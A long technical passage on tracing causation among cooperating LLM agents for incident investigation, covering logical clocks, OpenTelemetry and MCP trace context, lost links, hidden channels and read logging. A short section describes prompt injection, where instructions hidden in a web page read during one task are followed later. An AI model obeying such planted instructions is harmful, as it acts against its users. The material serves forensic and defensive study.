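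Comparisons stay exact without a central list of agents. In simulations with 128 participants, Almeida and colleagues measured just over 170 bytes per clock when the participants stayed the same and under 2,900 when they kept splitting and merging. A plain vector for 128 participants takes 512 bytes, or 2,560 if it includes a long identifier for each. So the clocks aren't especially small when agents come and go, but they can shrink again when helpers finish. However, an investigator can no longer read an entry as "Tester's third event", because the same share may have belonged to several agents.

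Plausible clocks have a fixed size but can show some concurrent events as ordered. A US patent, *Hierarchical vector clock*, gives the example of the R-entry vector, in which several processes share an entry. Suppose the clock in the outage example had two entries, the first shared by Planner and Deployer and the second by Researcher and Tester, and a receiver merged the lists before adding one to its own entry. Researcher's write would get (1,2) and Tester's test (2,2). Comparing them would place the write before the test, although no causal chain connects the two.

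A Bloom clock also has a fixed number of counters, but a hash function chooses which ones each event raises. Different events can raise the same counters, so one clock may appear to contain another by coincidence. *The Bloom Clock* (2019) gives a formula for the probability of this, which grows with the number of events between the two clocks. *Chrono* (2023), a design for peer-to-peer networks, notes that the counters eventually fill up so far that every such comparison gives a false link, unless everyone agrees to reset them.

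Both of these compressed clocks preserve every real link, so if they show no chain from an agent's action to the harm, there was none in the recorded messages. If they do show a chain, the investigator still has to find it in the logs.

### When the causal past holds nearly everything

Exact clocks can also mark too many events as possible causes. Because happens-before orders all of an agent's events, everything the agent has ever received is in the causal past of whatever it does next. If Deployer handles 40 deployments in one session, the causal past of the last one contains the other 39 and all the messages that led to them.

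Each message adds the sender's causal past to the receiver's. If every agent receives a message from one other agent in each round, the number of agents in a causal past can double each round, so ten rounds are enough to bring in 1,000 agents. An investigator then learns almost nothing from finding a particular agent in that past.

Security researchers encountered the same problem when tracing attacks through computer logs, and they call it dependency explosion. Their tools record which process read or wrote which file or network connection. Without better information, the tools treat each write as dependent on every earlier read by the same process, according to conference slides by Ma, Zhai and colleagues.

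Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a staged attack in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user kept an email program and a browser open for 29 minutes, viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the browser downloaded a trojan. Someone tracing the trojan backwards would reach the browser and then find 225 connections, any of which could have supplied the file.

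Choosing the connection closest in time to the file write would have given the wrong answer, a connection to Google. The browser had queued the write for another thread, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

Lee and colleagues built a system called BEEP that divides a long-running process into units of work. Most such programs run a loop that handles one request or click after another, and BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. It also logs where one unit leaves data in memory for another. In the staged attack, this reduced the graph from 354 links to 23 and still led back to the phishing email. Across three such attacks, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average.

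Dividing a process in the wrong place loses real links, though. An earlier tool, TASER, divided processes at their network reads. In the same case, it left 145 links but lost the path to the phishing email. BEEP can also lose links, because it learns from training runs which memory links to log. When Ma, Zhai and colleagues tested it for their paper *MPI*, they had not used the browser's "Go back" button in training, so the chain broke at a page where the user had clicked it.

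### Does a context window justify the assumption?

The case for linking every act to every earlier input is stronger for an LLM agent than for a browser. A browser that saves a file from one tab normally doesn't use the page in another. An agent's context can hold text from several tasks at once, so something the agent read for one task can affect the next. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages or emails. If an agent reads such a page during its third task and follows the instructions during its seventh, an investigator who divided the log by task would wrongly rule out the page as a cause.

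For agents, then, the contents of the context are probably a better guide to causation than the task is. But contexts are temporary, and what happens to the causal links depends on how the context ends.

If the software cuts the oldest text from the context to make room, that text can no longer affect the model directly. It may still affect the model indirectly, through notes and messages that the agent wrote while the text was there and that remain in the context. An investigator who drops every link to the removed text will miss this indirect influence.

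Summarising narrows the path without closing it. Suppose Deployer's software summarises the session after the thirtieth deployment. Happens-before still puts all 30 in the causal past of the fortieth, and correctly so, since any of them could have affected the summary. But only what got into the summary could have travelled further by that route. An investigator who has the summary can read it and see whether it mentions, say, a faulty instruction from the third deployment. (An instruction can also affect a summary without appearing in it, for instance by causing the model to leave out a warning.)

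A full memory reset does break the chain, unless the agent reads something it left behind, such as a file of notes. If the log keeps using the same agent name, the rule that links each agent's events in sequence creates a false link across the reset. Treating the new context as a new process avoids this, as it does when an agent restarts after a crash. The software must then record that the new process read the notes, or a real link will be missing.

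The most useful record would list what was in the context at each model call. An investigator could then start from that text instead of from everything the agent had ever done. Another option, which *Causality Is Expensive* suggests for databases, is to record only declared dependencies, as when a reply names the message it answers. This adds very little overhead, but an agent may not be able to identify everything that influenced it.

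### What counts as one process

So far we have treated each agent as one process with one sequence of events. Tarafdar and Garg, in *Happened Before is the Wrong Model for Potential Causality*, object that events inside one process can be independent of each other.

*Debugging in a Distributed World* gives an example of two processes that must never be in a protected section of code at the same time. In the recorded run, a message from one process to the other orders their visits, so a check based on happens-before finds no danger. But a process may run several threads, and the thread that handled the message may have been independent of the one that entered the section. The visits could then overlap on another run, a fault the check misses because it treats the message as a causal link.

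Tarafdar and Garg order two events in a process only if one depends on the other. Extended vector clocks can track this order, but some searches become much harder. For example, checking whether several local conditions could all have held at once is efficient under happens-before but NP-complete in their model, so no known method is fast in every case.

Parallel tool calls create the same problem for agents. Suppose an agent requests three calls in one batch, to read file A, read file B and write file C. The software logs them as they finish, with C last. Happens-before then links the read of A to the write of C, but the model composed the text for C before it had seen A. The correct graph has three separate branches that start at the request and join when the results enter the context.

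In the outage, if Deployer requested the file and the deployment in the same batch, the log might still show d2 before d3. The wrong setting would have reached the service anyway, because the deployment command reads the file itself. But Deployer would have chosen to deploy without seeing the file, so nobody could accuse it of overlooking what the file contained.

If a lead agent and its sub-agents are logged under one session name, and an investigator treats the session as one process, each sub-agent will seem to depend on whatever the others did earlier. It's better to give each sub-agent its own sequence of events, with one link from the lead's instructions to the sub-agent and another from the sub-agent's report back to the lead. Interval tree clocks suit this arrangement because splitting and merging are their basic operations.

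There may be no single best unit. Ma and colleagues found the loop iterations that BEEP uses as units too small for people to interpret, because five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs produced thousands of nodes. Their own system lets a programmer mark the parts of a program that represent a tab, a website or a window, so an analyst can view the same attack by tab or by site. For agents, the unit could be the session, the context, the task or the single tool call. A report that says one agent's work "preceded" another's should state which unit it used.

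### What wall clocks can add

No chain connects Researcher's write and Tester's test, so they are concurrent no matter how carefully anyone chooses the units. Only physical time could show which came first, but clock skew, the difference between two clocks' readings at the same moment, can make timestamps unreliable.

Suppose the test came first. Tester's clock is 80 milliseconds fast, Deployer's is 20 milliseconds slow, and Researcher's is right. The table gives times in milliseconds after noon.

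| Event | True time | Clock reading | Hybrid logical clock |
| :-- | --: | --: | :-- |
| Tester tests the old version | 90 | 170 | (170, 0) |
| Tester sends the "pass" | 100 | 180 | (180, 0) |
| Deployer receives the "pass" | 130 | 110 | (180, 1) |
| Researcher writes the wrong setting | 150 | 150 | (150, 0) |

When the log is sorted by clock reading, Deployer appears to receive the "pass" 70 milliseconds before Tester sent it. This must be wrong, because a message can't be received before it is sent. The readings also put Researcher's write before the test, which is wrong too, but there is no message to reveal the mistake.

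A hybrid logical clock fixes the visible error, a receipt stamped earlier than its sending. According to course notes from Rutgers University, each timestamp combines the latest physical time that the agent's software has read from its own clock or received in a message with a counter that distinguishes events sharing that time. If Deployer's clock reads 110 when a message marked 180 arrives, the receipt gets (180, 1), just after the sending. If all clocks are within some margin of the true time, the physical part of the timestamp stays within that margin too.

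These timestamps take up very little space, and an investigator can use them to look up what happened around noon. But like Lamport's single counters, they put concurrent events in an arbitrary order, so the write still comes before the test in the table.

A more honest record would give each reading as a range. If every clock is within 80 milliseconds of the true time, the write happened between 70 and 230 and the test between 90 and 250. The ranges overlap, so the order remains open. Readings more than 160 milliseconds apart would settle it. Since models often take seconds over a step, ranges of this size would be good enough for many questions about agents, provided that the logs contain times at all. (The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rebuild theirs.)

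When ranges overlap, one order may still be more likely than the other. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) calculates this from the pattern of each clock's past corrections, but the likelier orders for different pairs of events can contradict each other. Suppose event A happened at 2, 4 or 9 milliseconds, B at 1, 6 or 8, and C at 3, 5 or 7, with each time equally likely and the three events' errors independent. Then B came before A with a probability of 5/9, and the same probability holds for C before B and for A before C. No sorted list can respect all three. Such cycles also appeared in the paper's simulations of a data centre, so its method produces only a partial order.

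Perfect clocks would remove the skew, but according to the notes from Rutgers, a timestamp may not reflect when a change became visible elsewhere. If Researcher saved the wrong setting at 50 milliseconds and the storage system took another 100 to pass it on, Tester could still have read the old version at 90. An investigator would need a record of what the read returned to find out which version Tester used.

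## Spans, traces and how context is passed between agents

Engineers usually use distributed tracing, and rarely vector clocks, to follow one piece of work across many machines. Tracing attaches a label to each request. Unlike a vector clock, the label stays short however many agents take part, but tracing records less about the order of events.

### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

Google engineers made the method widely known in 2010 with a paper on Dapper, the company's internal tracing system. One web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, so an engineer who knew only that a search had been slow couldn't tell which service to look at.

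Dapper records work as spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a service's handling of one request, and has a name, start and end times, and an identifier. It also has the identifier of its parent, which is the span that made the call, and a trace identifier shared by every span that follows from the original request. The root span has no parent. A trace is the set of spans with the same trace identifier.

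Suppose an agent calls a search service, which calls a database:

1. The agent's software picks a random trace identifier and starts a span. It sends the trace identifier and the span's identifier with its request.
2. The search service starts its own span, copies the trace identifier and stores the agent's span identifier as the parent.
3. The search service calls the database, sending the same trace identifier and its own span identifier, and the database does likewise.
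4. Each program saves its finished span on its own machine.
5. A collecting program later gathers the spans, groups them by trace identifier and places each one under its parent.

Passing the identifiers with each request is called context propagation. The finished spans travel separately. Dapper does not send them back with the replies, partly because a service may reply before all the work it started elsewhere has ended.

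Recording every request would have slowed Google's busiest services, so the first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, traced about one request in 1,024. This is enough to find slow code, because a common fault will show up in the requests that are traced. But it is a poor basis for investigating a single outage, because the chance that the relevant request was traced is about 0.1%.

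The programs in a trace also have to agree on whether to keep it. If four agents each kept a random 10% of their spans, all four would keep their spans for the same task only once in 10,000 tasks. Tracing software therefore usually decides at the root, before the task's outcome is known, and passes the decision to the other programs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists details that may matter for this decision and are available at the start, including the type of operation, the provider and the model.

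The alternative is to collect all the spans first and then keep only the interesting traces, such as those with errors. This could still miss the four-agent outage, because every tool call in it may have succeeded.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common span format and libraries for producing spans. Its spans add several fields to Dapper's basic ones, including attributes (named details such as the model used), a status and a kind. When one program calls another, the caller normally records a span of kind "client", and the program that answers records a span of kind "server" as a child of the client span.

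These pairs can reveal clock errors. In the earlier clock example, Tester sent its message at 180 milliseconds and Deployer received it at 110, each by its own clock. Suppose Deployer had also sent a reply at 150, and Tester had received it at 260. Deployer's clock must be at least 70 milliseconds behind Tester's, since otherwise the message would have arrived before Tester sent it. It can be at most 110 behind, since otherwise the reply would have arrived before Deployer sent it. The true difference was 100. A one-way message gives only one of these limits.

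### One header, field by field

Programs from different companies can share a trace only if they write the identifiers in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines a format called Trace Context. Its main field is `traceparent`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, gives this example:

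`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Field | Meaning |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `00` | Version | The version of the format |
| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Trace identifier | 16 bytes, the same throughout the trace |
| `00f067aa0ba902b7` | Parent identifier | 8 bytes, identifying the span that is making this request |
| `01` | Flags | The final bit is 1 if the sender has chosen to record the trace |

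The program that receives this value starts a span with a new identifier and stores `00f067aa0ba902b7` as the parent. When it makes a request of its own, it replaces the old span identifier with its new one, so the value never contains more than one step of history.

A `traceparent` value is 55 characters long, compared with 8,000 bytes for the vector clock of 1,000 agents. But two vector clocks are enough to establish the order of two events, whereas two `traceparent` values with the same trace identifier show only that the requests belong to the same trace. To learn more, the investigator needs the spans between them, and a missing span breaks the chain of parent links at that point.

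Two other fields can travel with `traceparent`. The `tracestate` field holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds named values that a developer wants every later program to have. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agents on Kubernetes, uses baggage to carry the identifiers of the user who delegated authority and the agent doing the work. Later programs can use these identifiers to decide whether to allow a request. If the software also copies them into the spans, an investigator can use them to connect a distant tool call to the user it was made for.

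A developer could put a vector clock in the baggage, but baggage usually travels only with requests, not replies. The clock wouldn't reflect what an agent learned from a reply unless the developer added the clock to replies too.

### Spans for agents

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply standard names for agent operations and their details, which a span format alone doesn't specify. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent (`create_agent`) and giving it work (`invoke_agent`). Other operations include `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call.

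Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes a later addition, `invoke_workflow`, for work that follows a predetermined path. In its research assistant example, one `invoke_agent` span has five children: a model call that decides to search, the web search, a second model call, a summarising tool and a final model call.

The conventions also define an attribute, `gen_ai.input.messages`, that holds the chat history in the order the model received it. This record of what was in the context at each model call would help most with a long-running agent. The attribute is optional because prompts often contain private information, and according to Greptime, tracing software leaves such content out by default. A company can also store the text elsewhere under stricter access rules and put only a reference in the span. Without the text, the trace shows that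 a model call took place and how many tokens went in, but an investigator can't check whether the input included a particular instruction.

#### Calls to tools

Until recently, an agent and the tool server it called often produced two unconnected traces. Version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) so that the server's span can appear under the agent's. If the agent's own software already records the tool call, the MCP tracing adds details to that span instead of creating another, so the call isn't counted twice.

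MCP messages carry the `traceparent` value in a field called `_meta`. Web services normally put it in an HTTP header, but many MCP servers are local programs that exchange text with the agent directly, without HTTP. The `_meta` field works with or without HTTP, as the monitoring company OpenObserve points out.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in that field. According to an MCP proposal, without fixed names one developer might add a prefix that another's software didn't look for, which would break the trace. The reserved names allow a trace to run from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next.

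Each MCP request must carry its own context. The protocol forbids servers to treat an open connection as a conversation, because unrelated tasks may share it. But the specification only sets the format of the trace fields and doesn't require requests to include them. MCP's official Ruby library passes the three trace values on unchanged but, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, leaves developers to connect them to tracing software.

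#### Calls between agents

The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to the programs people use to control them, such as editors. Cole proposed reserving the same three names in this protocol in *Meta Field Propagation Conventions*, and the project completed the change in June 2026. Sending the values is optional here too.

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 for agents built by different organisations. It runs largely over HTTP, so agents can pass trace context in the ordinary `traceparent` header. A message can also list earlier tasks it refers to. This could help an investigator, because an agent may draw on several tasks even though only one caller sends it the message.

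All of these methods attach context to a request. When one agent writes a shared file and another reads it, no request passes from the writer to the reader, so none of these methods covers the link that mattered in the outage.

### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry marks its conventions for generative AI as "Development", so names and structures may still change. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) also described them as experimental in mid-2026.

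According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), OpenTelemetry moved the GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and marked the old copies as deprecated. A reader who found an old copy could conclude that OpenTelemetry had abandoned the conventions. Wang (*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026) checked the new repository on 21 August and found no official release. None of the headline summaries that Datadog published up to October mentions a move to stable status.

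An investigator may find that two agents recorded the same thing under different names. For example, version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the model provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but existing tools should keep their old names unless a developer switches them over. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, also found that tools described as following the conventions often depart from them. According to a November 2026 post from OpenTelemetry, someone has to map each agent framework to the conventions and update the mapping as the framework changes.

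The trace and parent identifiers don't depend on any of this, because they come from the W3C's format. An investigator can therefore have a complete tree of spans with inconsistent labels, which is inconvenient but much better than an incomplete tree with consistent labels.

### The outage as a trace

Suppose the company with the four agents had traced everything. Every message included a `traceparent` value, every program used it correctly, and the collector kept every span. The trace would look like this, with the events from the earlier table in brackets:

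```
Planner hands out the tasks (p1, p2)
├── Researcher handles its task (r1)
│   └── writes the shared file (r2)
└── Tester handles its task (t1)
    ├── tests the settings (t2)
    └── sends "pass" (t3)
        └── Deployer handles the "pass" (d1)
            ├── reads the shared file (d2)
            └── deploys the settings (d3)
```

Researcher's write and Deployer's read are on separate branches that meet only at Planner. An investigator who starts at the deployment and follows the parent links upwards will reach Deployer, the "pass", Tester and Planner, but not Researcher. Using vector clocks without a clock on the file also led to Researcher being wrongly ruled out.

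The tree also omits some of the ordering that those clocks captured. Tester's test and Deployer's reading of the file both happen before the deployment, because each agent's events form a sequence. But neither is on the path up from the deployment, because the test is a sibling of the "pass" and the read is a sibling of the deployment.

### Siblings

Spans with the same parent are siblings, and the tree records only their timestamps, not their causal order. If one agent produced both spans sequentially on one clock, the timestamps are usually enough to recover the order. If the siblings ran on different machines, as Researcher's and Tester's did, clock skew makes sorting by timestamp unreliable. If they were parallel tool calls, the order in which they finished may mean nothing.

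This matters more for agents than for most web services. In Greptime's example, the result of the web search goes into the second model call, so the search may have shaped everything the agent did afterwards, but the spans for the search and that call are siblings with no link between them. Retries have the same problem. Kube Agentic Networking recommends giving all attempts at a task the same trace identifier and notes that agents often change the arguments or the tool between attempts. The first attempt's failure may have prompted the second, but if both have the same parent, the tree shows only that both happened.

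### Who called whom

A parent link records which agent made a call, but the call may depend on another agent's work. Suppose Tester had returned its "pass" to Planner, and Planner had then called Deployer. Deployer's span would be directly under Planner's, and Tester's span would no longer be on the path from the deployment to the root, even though Deployer would still be relying on the same test. Happens-before treats Tester's reply the same as any other message, so the test would remain in the deployment's causal past.

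Parent links can also overstate a parent's influence on its child. If Planner sends Tester's task one minute into a ten-minute span, nothing Planner learns in the remaining nine minutes can affect that task. The parent link only establishes that the parent span started before the child did, not that the child finished first. A child span can outlast its parent, as Dapper's designers found with services that replied early. In one of Kube Agentic Networking's examples, a gateway spends 17 milliseconds on a request from a tool call that lasts 12, though that may be a mistake in an invented example.

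### Joining several results

Each span has at most one parent, so a step that combines several results can record only one of them as its parent. If Researcher had also sent Deployer a message, "new setting written", and Deployer had waited for both this message and Tester's before acting, the two messages would have the same trace identifier but different parent identifiers. If the software chose Tester's message as the parent, the tree would contain no link from Researcher to Deployer, whereas a vector clock would still show that Researcher's message came before Deployer's action.

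The Dapper paper describes a related problem with systems that save up several requests and write them to disk together. The trace tree assigns the whole write to just one of those requests.

OpenTelemetry's span links let a span refer to any number of other spans, in the same trace or in different ones, by their trace and span identifiers. Deployer's span could have Tester's message as its parent and a link to Researcher's message. The software has to create this link, so it must keep both `traceparent` values until Deployer acts.

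In the actual outage, Researcher sent no message, so there was no value to keep, and the file would have to carry one. When Researcher writes the file, its software could store two identifiers with the contents, one for the trace and one for the writing span, which together take 24 bytes. When Deployer reads the file, its software could add a link from the read to that write. This is the same fix as storing a vector clock with the file, except that the link points to one write instead of summarising everything before it.

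With span links added, the trace is a graph rather than a tree. The investigator can find the deployment's causal past by working backwards through parent links, span links and each agent's own sequence of events. That search now leads from the deployment to the read, and from the read to Researcher's write.

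## Missing links and how they are recovered

In the outage, a span link from Deployer's read to Researcher's write will exist only if someone has set up the software to store identifiers with the file and look for them on every read. A missed link is a real causal path that is absent from the record. Records can have many missed links even when every agent is honest and every program works as intended.

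### How traces lose links

A program in the middle of a trace has to keep the `traceparent` value it received while it works, then attach an updated value to each request it sends. A library can lose the value by handing the work to another thread or by building the outgoing request from scratch. The next program then receives no trace identifier, so it picks a new one and starts a root span. The investigator ends up with two traces that each look complete.

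A different error arises if the program passes the old value on unchanged and records no span of its own. If Tester's software did this, Deployer's span would appear directly under Planner's, and an investigator could conclude that Planner itself had ordered the deployment.

When an agent puts a background job in a queue, the `traceparent` value in its request covers only the delivery to the queue. Unless the software also stores the value with the job, the trace won't connect the agent to the program that later picks the job up. Even if the value is stored, a long delay can split the trace. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) describes how Meta's tracing system, Canopy, collects the records of a trace as they arrive. If the gap between arrivals is too long, Canopy splits the trace and uses only the part before the gap for further processing.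 An agent that waits overnight for a person's approval could easily leave such a gap.

Sampling can remove part or all of a trace. Canopy lets each service set its own sampling policy, so a trace may begin deep in the system, without the calls that led there, or stop at a service whose policy is not to continue it. The policies also cap the amount of trace data, and a cap removes the most when traffic surges, which may be when something is going wrong. In a later dissertation, Huye adds that tracing systems drop records during overloads.

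Traces often stop at the edge of a company. A gateway may discard trace values that arrive from outside and start a new trace, so that outsiders can't choose the company's identifiers or make it record their requests. If an outside firm ran Deployer, the customer's trace would end with Tester's "pass" and the firm's would begin there. An investigator could join the two traces only if one side had stored the other's identifiers.

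In all these cases, a request could have carried the identifier, but agents that communicate through a shared file or shared memory have no such request to carry it.

### Hidden channels

A hidden channel is a path of influence that the tracing does not record. In *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, Cheriton and Skeen (1993) used hidden channels to argue against a design that was popular at the time. In that design, the network software delivered messages in an order consistent with happens-before, so that no program would receive a message before the messages that might have caused it.

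In one example, two copies of a factory control program share a database. A request to start processing lot A goes to the first copy, and soon afterwards a request to stop goes to the second. Each copy updates the database and then announces the change to other programs. The database records the two changes in the right order, but the copies never exchanged a message, so their announcements are concurrent under happens-before. The network may therefore deliver "stop" before "start", and a program that receives them in that order will treat the lot as still being processed.

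In another example, the hidden channel is a fire. One program detects a fire and sends a warning. A second program detects that the fire has gone out and reports it. The fire then starts again, and the first program sends another warning. If the "fire out" message reaches a third program last, that program will wrongly conclude that there is no fire. Agents can affect each other through the outside world in the same way, such as when one agent fills a disk and causes another agent's job to fail.

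For the database, Cheriton and Skeen recommended storing a version number with each record and including it in the announcements. A program that received "stop, version 8" and then "start, version 7" could then put them in the right order. They argued that an application with version numbers no longer needed the network to order its messages.

They also admitted in a footnote that news of a change can travel through an outside channel before the database has made the change final. In their experience this rarely mattered, because computers were much faster than outside channels, except when transactions were very long. Agents may make such long transactions common, since an agent can spend minutes between reading a file and saving its changes. If Researcher told Deployer that a new setting was ready before saving it, Deployer could open the file and still get the old setting.

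Birman had developed Isis, a toolkit that enforced causal delivery by default, and considered Cheriton and Skeen's criticism unfair. They had claimed that the overhead on messages grew with the square of the number of processes. In *Building Secure and Reliable Network Applications* (1995), Birman replied that for messages within a group, a vector clock needs only one entry per active sender, and a group rarely has more than two or three active senders. Birman also doubted that ordinary programmers would write their own ordering protocols, which are hard to get right, and expected most applications to go without them.

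According to the Papers We Love summary of *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, Birman argued that examples with hidden channels, which are communication paths outside the system, do not invalidate the guarantees that a system gives for its own messages. He meant causal delivery as a baseline to which applications could add stronger mechanisms. By 1995 he conceded that causal ordering across a whole system was unlikely to become standard. A reading group at MIT CSAIL (2013) judged that the side that favoured performance and left safety to applications seemed to have won, at least for data stores.

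For an investigator, a complete record matters much more than the overhead of ordering messages during a run. Cheriton and Skeen's argument holds whatever the overhead, because no way of handling messages can recover a link that no message carried. But Birman's doubt about programmers is a good reason to have the file store or operating system keep the record, rather than rely on every agent's developer to remember to add version numbers.

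### How often traces break

The best measurements of missing links come from ordinary software made of many small services. Huye and colleagues studied 6.5 million traces that Meta collected on 21 December 2022 from three important business functions. They looked for branches where the calling service had recorded a call but the called service had not. The causes were rate limits, dropped records and services with no tracing.

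In traces from Meta's ranking service, which orders items such as the posts in a user's feed, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended this way. None of the missing services could be identified as a database, where a path would normally end, so the traces didn't show how much more work followed. Most of the ranking traces were intact, though, because they averaged only 2.3 levels. Huye and colleagues found that breaks in the other two groups also came mainly in paths deeper than the average trace.

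The more levels of delegation a trace has, the more likely it is to lose a link. In the trace of the outage, the deployment is five levels deep, below Planner, Tester, the "pass" and Deployer. If each step in a chain keeps its context 95% of the time, and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps stays intact only about 60% of the time.

Alibaba has also published trace data, and many of its traces contain contradictory records. DOCC Lab's *Characterizing microservice architectures* reports on Casper, a 2024 method for reconstructing them. Discarding every inconsistent trace left 58.32% of the 2021 traces accurately reconstructed. Casper raised this to 83.82%, but about one in six still could not be reconstructed accurately. For the 2022 data, the accurately reconstructed share rose from 86.42% to 98.6%.

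These figures don't transfer directly to agents. Engineers wrote the code for Meta's and Alibaba's services in advance, but an agent can write a script or choose a tool that nobody has prepared for tracing, so its traces could be worse.

### Logging reads and writes

The most direct way to expose a shared file as a channel is for the file store to log who reads it as well as who writes to it. Suppose the store in the outage gives the file a new version number after every write. Its log might contain these entries:

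| Entry | Agent | Operation | Version |
| --: | :-- | :-- | --: |
| 1 | Tester | Read the settings file | 7 |
| 2 | Researcher | Wrote the settings file | 8 |
| 3 | Deployer | Read the settings file | 8 |

Deployer's read returned version 8, which Researcher's write had created. A reads-from link runs from the write of a value to a later read that returns it, so the investigator adds r2 → d2 to the graph. Because Deployer read the file before deploying it, Researcher's write is now in the causal past of the deployment. The link is recorded, and neither agent had to pass on an identifier or a clock.

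The log also shows that Tester read only version 7, so its "pass" cannot have covered the wrong setting. But it doesn't show whether Researcher wrote the setting before or after Tester sent the "pass", because that message never went through the store. If Tester had saved its result in the same store, the order of the two entries would have shown which came first.

Reads-from links connect a read only to the write that supplied its value. Treating the store as one more process in the happens-before graph would create false links, because all its entries would form a single chain. Tester's read would then appear as a possible influence on Researcher's write, although reading a file passes nothing to the next agent that changes it.

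A reads-from link identifies the last writer, who may not have written the part that caused the damage. If Researcher had only corrected a spelling mistake in version 8, the wrong setting might have come from another agent's version 5. To find out, the investigator has to compare the stored versions, which is impossible if the store keeps only the latest one.

Some logs give weaker evidence. Without version numbers, the investigator has to assume that each read returned the most recent write. The link is then only probable, because a cache or a slow copy of the data may have returned an older write. The store may also record only an account name that several agents share. In that case the link from write to read is certain, but it is unclear which agent wrote the data and which one read it.

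### What read logs reveal about agents

Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* treats agents that share memory much like database transactions. In each operation, the agent reads some values and the list of available tools, the model works out what to do, and the agent then commits its writes and tool choice. A log records what the agent read, what it wrote, and its position at the read and at the commit.

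Khan's constructed example is a travel booking. A flight agent reads the date 14 June and starts drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books for the 14th, although no component has failed. A log that records only writes would show the new date followed by a booking for the old one, which looks like a mistake by the flight agent. If the log also records reads, an investigator can see that the date was correct when the agent read it.

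This is stale generation, and software can detect it with a simple rule. It flags an operation if another agent wrote a different value to something the operation had read, after that read and before the operation committed. The log supports similar checks for three other problems:

- A phantom tool is one that an agent plans to use on the basis of a list of tools that has since changed.
- A causal cascade occurs when an agent acts on another agent's output that is later withdrawn.
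- Tool-effect reordering means that the effects of tool calls happen in a different order from the one in which the agents committed them.

Khan gave computer-checked proofs that the detectors find every case that fits the formal definitions and nothing else. The definitions assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models often don't. So a detector can show that the flight agent used an old date, but not that the agent would have booked differently with the new one.

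In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions for one kind of work, 35% for another and 100% for a third. Khan designed the first and third kinds of task to produce low and high rates, so the figures show how strongly the rate depends on the kind of work but can't be used to estimate how common stale generation is.

Khan also used the regression test from ByteDance's agent application deer-flow to reproduce a known bug in it, a silent lost update. In a lost update, two writers start from the same version, each makes a change, and the second save erases the first writer's change. A list of writes would look normal, because it would show only one save after another. Recording reads as well reveals the problem by showing that both writers started from the same version.

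A store that records reads can also reject work based on outdated data. One approach checks at commit whether anything the agent read has changed, which added about 8% to the number of tokens on one workload. Another locks the data while the agent works, and cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A looser version of the commit check skips operations that write nothing, and it still let stale results through at a rate of 3% on the middle workload. It would not have caught Tester either, because Tester read the settings and sent a message but wrote nothing to the store.

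In causal cascades, what each agent read determines whose work depends on a withdrawn plan. Khan tested three families of models on a workload in which a supervising agent could retract its plan, which it did in 120 sessions. Software that tracked the dependencies kept agents' work from depending on a retracted plan in all 120 sessions, while every one of them went wrong without it.

### Inferring calls from timing

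If nobody recorded which request led to which call, timing may narrow the possibilities. In 2003, Aguilera and colleagues developed methods for this that treat each program as a black box and use only the messages going in and out.

Suppose a gateway handles a request from Researcher between 0 and 400 milliseconds and one from Tester between 100 and 700. It makes two database calls, from 150 to 350 and from 450 to 650, and nothing in either call identifies the request that caused it. If the gateway replies only after its database work has finished, the later call must belong to Tester, because Researcher's request had already ended. If each request also leads to exactly one database call, the earlier call must belong to Researcher.

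If both requests had lasted until 700 milliseconds, either assignment would have fitted. Five requests that overlap completely can be paired with five calls in 120 ways. The software then has to use statistics, such as the usual delay between a request and the call it triggers, to choose the most likely combination. TraceWeaver, a more recent system, narrows the choice further using knowledge of which services normally call which.

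The resulting links are only probable. Even when only one pairing remains, it depends on assumptions about how the program works, and an early reply or an unexpected extra call can make it wrong. Methods that find typical delays across thousands of requests are good for locating a slow service, but someone investigating an outage needs to know what happened in that particular case.

Methods that infer links from timing assume typical delays or fixed call patterns, which agents may not have. A model may take two seconds over one step and two minutes over the next, and it chooses its calls as it goes. But an agent usually handles far fewer requests at once than a busy web service, which leaves fewer pairings to consider. Timing also can't show what an agent took from a file, so if Deployer read the settings shortly after Researcher saved them, that is only a reason to check the link.

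### Recording at the operating system

Programs depend on the operating system to open files, start other programs and use the network, so software that records these operations can capture activity even in programs that have no tracing. This helps with agents because they often work through shell commands. The log of Deployer's tool calls might contain only the command to run a script, while the operating system's log would also list the files the script opened.

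If Researcher and Deployer ran on one machine, the log would include Researcher's write, Deployer's read and their order, which is enough to link the two programs through the file. The log can still miss some reads, because a program can map a file into its memory and then read it without calling the operating system each time. If the file is on another company's server, the local log may show only encrypted traffic to that server.

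The operating system also identifies programs, not agents. If one program runs all four agents, Researcher's write and Deployer's read will carry the same process ID, and the investigator will need the transcripts to determine which agent performed each one.

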